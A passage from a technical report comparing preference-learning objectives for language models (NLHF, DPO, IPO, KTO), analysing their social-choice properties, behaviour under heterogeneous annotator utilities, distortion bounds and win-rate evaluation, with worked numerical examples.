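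The judge will also make mistakes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the original NLHF analysis assumes a known preference model, while Ye and colleagues (2024) study the case where the model belongs to a finite set of candidates. Small errors can change the policy greatly, as the jump from 20% to 100% shows, but they weaken its guarantee much less. If every predicted preference is within $e$ of the truth, no policy can beat the resulting equilibrium more than $\tfrac12+e$ of the time.

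Random label flips are even less of a problem. Uniform flips at a rate below one half shrink every margin by the same factor. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium depends only on the ratios between margins, so the flips don't change it. With a penalty, they act like a larger $\tau$, as they do for IPO. This assumes a judge that has learned the recorded preferences exactly, and noise can do more harm when data is limited. Swamy and colleagues found that SPO, which used each noisy comparison directly, did noticeably worse in some environments than a method whose reward model could average out the errors.

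### What happens to minorities

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the equilibrium can reflect a diverse population better than reward maximisation. In its example, three groups of nearly equal size have combined preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium policy gives each response about a third of the time, while the reward-maximising policy always gives the same one. As the group sizes change, the equilibrium shifts gradually, but the reward-maximising policy can switch suddenly to another response.

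That diversity comes from the cycle, and it disappears when there are only two responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 2025) point out that unpenalised NLHF always gives A if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, but always gives B if 2% of people switch from A to B.

Sampling more responses doesn't help once the policy has collapsed to a single response. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a model that offers $k$ responses and lets each user choose a favourite. They prove that the best possible guarantee against a model offering one response is a win rate of $k/(k+1)$, or 80% with four responses. For some populations, NLHF can't guarantee much more than 50% no matter how many responses it offers. Cai and Zheng reach the optimal rate with a game among $k+1$ players, in which each player's response competes against those of all the others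 together. Users then have to read several responses, or a second model has to choose for them.

### Properties that the equilibrium lacks

Kim and colleagues test NLHF without the KL penalty against four properties from voting theory. It satisfies Pareto efficiency, meaning the policy favours a response that everyone prefers. It fails the other three, including *monotonicity*, which requires that a response not become less likely when people rank it higher. The population below is an original example.

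| Ranking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 people | 40 people |
| C, A, B | 30 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 |
| **Equilibrium (A, B, C)** | 25%, 25%, 50% | 20%, 20%, 60% |

When ten people move A above B and nothing else changes, A's probability falls from 25% to 20%. A's larger margin over B raises the probability of C, the response that beats A. If those ten people actually prefer B to A, they gain by lying, because ranking A above B makes their favourite, C, more likely. Kim and colleagues propose a limit on such gains that depends on the size of the group, and NLHF exceeds that limit too.

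The remaining property is *population-proportional alignment*, which requires each response's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Choosing a person at random and giving her favourite response would satisfy all four properties, but pairwise data don't reveal how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair is split evenly. The pairs are also split evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but now B is the favourite of half the population instead of nobody. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey use only pairwise preferences, so the problem isn't specific to NLHF.

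Kim and colleagues' own method works out which shares of first choices are consistent with the pairwise data and keeps the policy close to them. It satisfies all four properties but does not guarantee a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B, a fully proportional policy gives A 60% of the time, and a policy that always gives A beats it 54% of the time. Developers can adjust a setting to move gradually from proportional representation towards always choosing the Condorcet winner.

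## Do these objectives maximise expected human value?

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that the KTO loss "directly maximizes the utility of generations", whereas earlier methods maximise the likelihood of people's preferences. If that were right, KTO would have a different kind of goal from DPO and IPO. They support the claim with a theorem about what preferences leave out, and also report a small test with human judges.

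### The same preferences can hide different values

DPO relies on the fact that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry preferences nor the policy that solves the reward objective. According to Theorem 4.2, this shift can still change how much people value the responses, if value is a logistic function of a reward's distance from a reference point.

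Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference point is 0. Their values are $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and $\sigma(0) = 0.50$. If we add 3 to both rewards, people still prefer the first response 73% of the time and the best policy is the same, but the values become 0.98 and 0.95. The benefit of getting the better response falls from 0.23 to 0.03. So comparisons look the same for a question with two mediocre answers and a question with two excellent ones.

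The proof relies only on the logistic function always increasing, so $\sigma(r + h - z_0)$ equals $\sigma(r - z_0)$ only when the added amount $h$ is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that maximising the likelihood of preferences doesn't necessarily maximise human utility.

The added amount is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't change which response people value most. It matters when training has to trade one prompt against another, because an improvement is worth more on a prompt with mediocre answers.

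The proof also assumes, as the paper states, that the reference point stays fixed while the rewards change. KTO's reference point is the average implied reward of the policy's responses. If people judged each response against the average reward of everything the model might have produced, adding 3 to every reward would also raise the reference point by 3, and no value would change.

KTO can't detect the added amount either. It calculates value from the implied reward, which depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Both versions of the reward lead to the same best policy, so at that policy KTO gives a response the same value whichever version is true. The theorem therefore shows that preferences don't identify values, but it doesn't show that KTO's loss measures them.

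### What KTO counts as utility

In KTO, a response's value depends on how far training has changed its probability. Before training, every response has an implied reward of 0 and, with a class weight of 1, a value of one half, however useful people find it. If training makes a response twenty times as likely, its implied reward is 3, whatever it says. People's judgements affect the value only through the label, which determines whether the value rises or falls with the implied reward.

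Ethayarajh and colleagues relate the implied reward to people's true reward at the solution of the reward objective, where $\beta$ times the implied reward equals the true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. This relation holds only once the policy is optimal, and even then the two sides of the comparison differ by $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt. Theorem 4.2 shows that this term changes the values if the reference point is fixed. The term cancels if the reference point moves with the rewards, but then the theorem no longer applies.

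KTO also averages value over the labelled responses in the dataset, whereas a policy's expected utility is an average over the responses the policy produces. Training can therefore raise the dataset average while moving probability to responses that nobody has rated.

The shape of the value function comes from experiments with money, and "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges that it is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". The paper describes $\beta$ as a measure of risk aversion, yet the recommended value depends on the model. For Llama-3 8B it is 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.10 without it, and for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct the corresponding values are 0.10 and 0.50. Users' attitudes to risk can't depend on whether developers fine-tuned the model first, so $\beta$ reflects what works in training. The class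 weights don't follow loss aversion either. Their recommended range comes from benchmark results and gives desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that "human-aware" is an analogy with hardware-aware computing and doesn't mean that a simple loss fully captures human behaviour. They also warn that a more helpful model could benefit one person at the expense of society, and that the groups who labelled public datasets don't represent the wider population.

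### The 2024 human evaluation

For the human test, Ethayarajh and colleagues took 256 prompts from OpenAssistant conversations and generated responses with two Mistral 7B models, one trained with KTO and the other with DPO. Workers at an annotation service chose between each model's response and the one in the dataset. Excluding questions that needed specialist knowledge left 214 comparisons per model.

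| Judge | KTO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 5.2 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. KTO's lead is statistically significant with human judges but not with GPT-4. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that Theorem 4.2 helps explain why the lead is larger with human judges. But the two leads differ by only 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 if we treat the samples as independent, so the difference may be due to chance.

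The workers also gave preferences, and Theorem 4.2 shows that preferences can't identify values. Their choices are evidence that people often like KTO's responses, at least for this model and dataset, but they don't measure how much anyone valued those responses.

### When people value responses differently

So far, a single reward has stood for everyone. Suppose instead that 60% of people value A over B by 1.5, while 40% value B over A by 3, and that each person answers by a Bradley–Terry model with her own rewards. The first group chooses A 82% of the time and the second group chooses A 5% of the time. Overall, people choose A in

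$$0.6 \times 0.818 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 0.51$$

of comparisons. But the average utility of A minus that of B is $0.6 \times 1.5 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.3$, so B is better on average. The second group's preference is twice as strong, but this makes its choices only a little more consistent, at 95% compared with 82%.

The following table shows what each objective would do with unlimited comparisons and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often.

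| Policy | Chance of giving A | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 52% | −0.01 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 59% | −0.03 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 100% | −0.15 |
| NLHF, no KL penalty | 100% | −0.15 |
| Always B | 0% | +0.15 |

All four policies make the average person worse off. But the same comparisons could have come from a population in which everyone values A 0.04 more than B. In that population, all four policies improve average utility and always giving B reduces it. No objective trained only on these comparisons can improve average utility in both cases.

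Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few need that information to afford college. Training on these users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although mentioning it has the higher average utility.

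They prove that this problem has no general solution. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, any ranking method will differ from the order of average utility for some population. Their proof assumes that each person always chooses the response they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry, whenever there are at least two responses and two types of user.

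The figures 1.5 and 3 also rest on an assumption about how to compare people. Bradley–Terry measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, so it assigns weak preferences to someone who clicks carelessly and strong ones to someone who applies a rule strictly. Averaging utility in these units therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently, even though they may not care more about the outcome.

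### Why use an average?

A developer could aim for something other than the average, such as the utility of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues show that preferences don't contain enough information for most of these alternatives. Even if we knew which group gave each answer, we could learn each group's rewards only up to an added constant. They prove, under weak assumptions, that a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, is the only objective whose ranking of responses doesn't depend on the groups' unknown constants.

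For example, suppose one group's rewards for A and B are 2 and 0, and an equally large group's are 0 and 1. A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's. Adding 1 to both rewards of either group changes neither this difference nor any preference. But B is better for the worst-off group if the first group's rewards are raised, and A is better if the second group's are. Protecting the worst-off group therefore requires more than comparisons, such as a judgement about how well off each group is to begin with.

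Weighting people equally is a moral choice rather than a mathematical result. Shirali and colleagues regard the average as the natural default but note that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### When do Borda score and average utility agree?

DPO's implied rewards rank responses by Borda score, so DPO raises the probability of the right responses if this ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings match if everyone shares the same Bradley–Terry rewards. They also nearly match if every person's preferences are weak, because the logistic function is almost linear for small utility gaps, with $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$, and averaging people's choices is then almost the same as averaging their utilities.

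Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general condition under which the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the population's average plus a personal deviation. The deviations must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. The proof also requires some people to be close to indifferent between each pair. Under these conditions, more than half of people prefer one response to another exactly when its average utility is higher, and that share grows with the difference. The condition fails when one response divides people more than another, as the grant information does.

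Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people always choose the response they value more, and developers compare responses drawn uniformly at random, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's personal rankings. A response that a person ranks above 95% of the alternatives counts as 0.95 in the average, whether that person values it slightly more or vastly more than those alternatives. Borda score therefore tends to give too little weight to extreme utilities. They add that this can be an advantage, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

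Borda score can misrank options by average utility even when the majority is right on every pair. In the earlier example, 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Suppose the 51% value A at 1 and the others near 0, while the remaining 49% value A at 0 and the others near 0.5. A then has the highest average utility, 0.51 against about 0.25 for each of the others, and a majority prefers it to both. DPO and IPO still rank B first, because 90% of people prefer it to C.

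Shirali and colleagues describe another failure, in which training promotes a mediocre compromise. Three equally large groups compare summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they beat each alternative 50.3% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, DPO would raise their share of outputs only from 33% to 36%. Without a KL penalty, NLHF would produce only medium summaries, because they are the Condorcet winner.

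The Borda score also depends on how often developers sample each response for comparison, while average utility doesn't. Shirali and colleagues estimated groups' rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of them, a different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking of the answers, and in 136 it could change the top answer. In half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. The rate may be different for chatbot responses.

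### How much average utility can a method lose?

If no method can always find the best response, we can still measure how far short of it a method can fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

In their model, each person's utility $u$ for a response lies between 0 and 1, and she chooses by her own Bradley–Terry model:

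$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(y_1)-u(y_2)]\big).$$

The scale $\kappa$ is the same for everyone, and a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, with a finite set of responses and unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that developers draw both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, which gives every response some chance.

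The results depend on the quantity

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is small and close to $\kappa/2$ when it is large. NLHF's distortion is exactly $D(\kappa)$. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than this when there are many possible responses.

DPO and RLHF have the same distortion in this model. Without a KL limit, their worst-case distortion is always greater than $D(\kappa)$ and at most $D(\kappa)^2$. For large $\kappa$, it is at least about $\kappa$, which is twice NLHF's distortion.

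| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF's distortion | Upper bound for DPO and RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible scale and call the resulting distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. This distortion means that NLHF achieves at least 43% of the best average utility.

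IPO also ends up choosing the response with the highest Borda score as its regularisation vanishes, so the bounds without a KL limit apply to it too. The paper leaves open the distortion of methods other than RLHF, DPO and NLHF, so it gives no such guarantee for KTO.

### Where the bounds come from

The proofs replace the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L = \tfrac14$. The straight line from its midpoint to its value at $\kappa$ has the smaller slope $\ell = (\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)/\kappa$. Let $U(y)$ be the average utility of response $y$. Because no utility is negative, these two slopes give

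$$P(y_1\succ y_2) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\,\big[L\,U(y_1) - \ell\,U(y_2)\big]$$

for the whole population. This also holds when policies take the place of single responses.

NLHF's policy $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, $\pi_{\text{best}}$. The left side is therefore at least zero when $\pi_N$ faces $\pi_{\text{best}}$, which gives

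$$\frac{U(\pi_{\text{best}})}{U(\pi_N)} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\ell} = D(\kappa).$$

The bound for DPO and RLHF is the square of $D(\kappa)$ because the argument for Borda score has to use the straight-line bounds twice, once for the winner and once for the response with the highest average utility.

The lower bound comes from a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best. At $\kappa = 4.6$, suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits about evenly, although the special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08. A method can do no better than pick a response at random, and with many responses it will usually miss the special one.

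If each person makes two or more comparisons, a method could look for patterns in that person's answers. Even then, the lower bound applies to RLHF, NLHF and any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to all the others.

### What changes under a KL limit

In language-model training, the policy must stay near the reference policy, so the fair benchmark is the best policy within the same KL limit. NLHF's distortion remains $D(\kappa)$ for any KL limit and reference policy, but the distortion of DPO and RLHF can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

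To see how, take $\kappa = 4.6$ and three responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Win rate against C | 4.6% | 4.9% | 50% |

Suppose 99% of the responses that developers draw for comparison are C. The Borda scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often people prefer each to C, so B ranks above A, although 70% of people prefer A to B. This does no harm if the policy can give C. But suppose the reference policy produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C, and the KL limit is $\log 2$. Training can move nearly all the probability to either A or B, but can hardly raise C's. DPO moves towards B and achieves an average utility of about 0.04, when 0.21 was possible. In a similar example at $\kappa = 10$, the best possible average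 utility is about 500 times what DPO achieves.

This failure occurs only when the compared responses come from a distribution very different from the reference policy's. Developers can avoid that mismatch by comparing the reference policy's own responses, but Gölz and colleagues don't know how large the distortion can be in that case. They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

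### Reading a distortion bound

A method with lower distortion has a better worst-case guarantee, but it can still do worse for some populations. In the example with summaries of different lengths, DPO achieved a higher average utility than NLHF. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, suppose each person values their less preferred response at 0. NLHF always gives A and achieves 75% of the best average utility, which is well above the guaranteed minimum. DPO, with its even reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, achieves 85% because it shifts less towards A, which has the lower average utility.

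The ratio also depends on where utility is zero. If everyone in the lower-bound example valued every response at 1 more, the special response's average utility would be 1.19 and the others' 1.08. The ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.1, although nobody's preferences had changed. The bounds are therefore most informative when a response can be worthless to someone.

### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that developers should evaluate policies by win rate, because it is the only measure that preference data supports without further assumptions. They set two conditions for a measure. When the prompt, the response and the opposing response are all fixed, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the response. In general, the score must be an average over prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses, weighted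 by how often each occurs. They prove that the only measures that satisfy both conditions have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the opponent and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h(q)=q$, this is the ordinary win rate. The proof is short because the second condition breaks any evaluation into single cases and the first determines the score for each of them.

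Average reward also has this form when preferences fit Bradley–Terry, with $h(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The best policy is then the same for every $h$ and every opponent. When preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, the best policy can depend on both. In the earlier cycle, always giving A does better than always giving C against the even reference policy, but C beats A in a direct comparison.

The theorem excludes average utility by definition, because comparisons don't determine it. This is a good reason not to claim that a win rate measures average utility, but it doesn't show that average utility is unimportant. In the example with the two groups, every measure of this form ranks A above B, even though B has higher average utility. Given the limits of comparison data, Zhang and Ranganath optimise what it can measure, while Shirali and colleagues recommend collecting other data.

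DPO doesn't reliably maximise win rate either. Its loss and the win rate can fall together, because the loss covers only recorded responses and the policy may move probability to worse responses that weren't recorded. In experiments by Zhang and Ranganath, methods that optimise win rate directly also did worse than the theory suggests, because their objectives are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. Zhang and Ranganath recommend that developers who use DPO measure win rate during training and keep the version with the highest win rate.

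### What ratings would add

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people could report their utilities directly, least-squares regression on those reports would converge to the average utility of each response, even if the model's input didn't identify who gave each report. In the example with the two groups, the average report for B would be 0.3 higher than for A.

Real ratings are less informative than that, since one person may use the whole of a ten-point scale while another gives everything a six or a seven. People can also exaggerate their ratings if they know that developers will average them. Using comparisons instead doesn't remove this incentive, because people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count too.

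KTO uses approval of single responses, which could in principle reveal average utility. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2011 observation by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia that if people vote for an option with a probability equal to its utility to them, the number of votes is an unbiased estimate of its total utility. The same would apply to thumbs-up if a user who valued a response at 0.3 approved of it 30% of the time. If users instead approve of everything above some personal standard, a thumbs-up from a mildly satisfied user counts as much as one from a delighted user.

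### What annotator identities would add

Even a little information about who gave each answer helps. Suppose developers ask everyone in the two groups to compare A and B twice, and each answer is independent. People would repeat their first choice 78% of the time, compared with only 50% if everyone were almost indifferent. Developers could then easily tell apart two populations that single comparisons could not distinguish, though in practice people might repeat a choice because they remember it.

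Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people's utilities vary, then add a correction for this variation to the DPO loss. In the two-group example, DPO's implied reward gap corresponds to a lead of 0.04 for A, although B is actually ahead by 0.3. In a calculation made for this report, if training starts from an even policy, the correction at its theoretical strength increases A's lead to 0.09, while doubling the correction puts B ahead by 0.24. Shirali and colleagues also found in a simulation that doubling the correction brought the policy closer to the best one.

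Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can reliably recover this variation without any information about annotators. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates it from anonymous comparisons by assuming a particular form for the spread of utilities. The estimate can still serve as a warning. On Anthropic's data, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers combined the labels. The drop shows that the labels follow different criteria, but not which policy has the highest average utility.

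With an answer from every type of user on every pair, a method can find the best policy exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove this for a loss that uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Represent the two groups by a panel of five, three who value A over B by 1.5 and two who value B over A by 3. The odds that the panel unanimously chooses A rather than B are the product of the members' odds:

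$$e^{3\times1.5\,-\,2\times3} = e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22.$$

The exponent is five times the average gap of −0.3, so unanimous panels correctly favour B, by 82% to 18%. But the panel is unanimous less than 1% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss of this kind that yields the best policy has to discard every pair on which people disagree.

They tested the loss on Llama-3 8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implied rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. They resampled the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels discarded in the process.

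Developers can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data for DPO with the average. In the two-group example, the models would learn reward gaps of 1.5 and −3, and the weighted average would correctly favour B. This method requires more training and storage, and developers have to know each annotator's type.

If developers can also recognise a user's type when the model responds, they can give each type its favourite response. This would raise average utility by 0.9 compared with always giving B. The difference between always giving B and always giving A is a third of that, 0.3. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may still be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.
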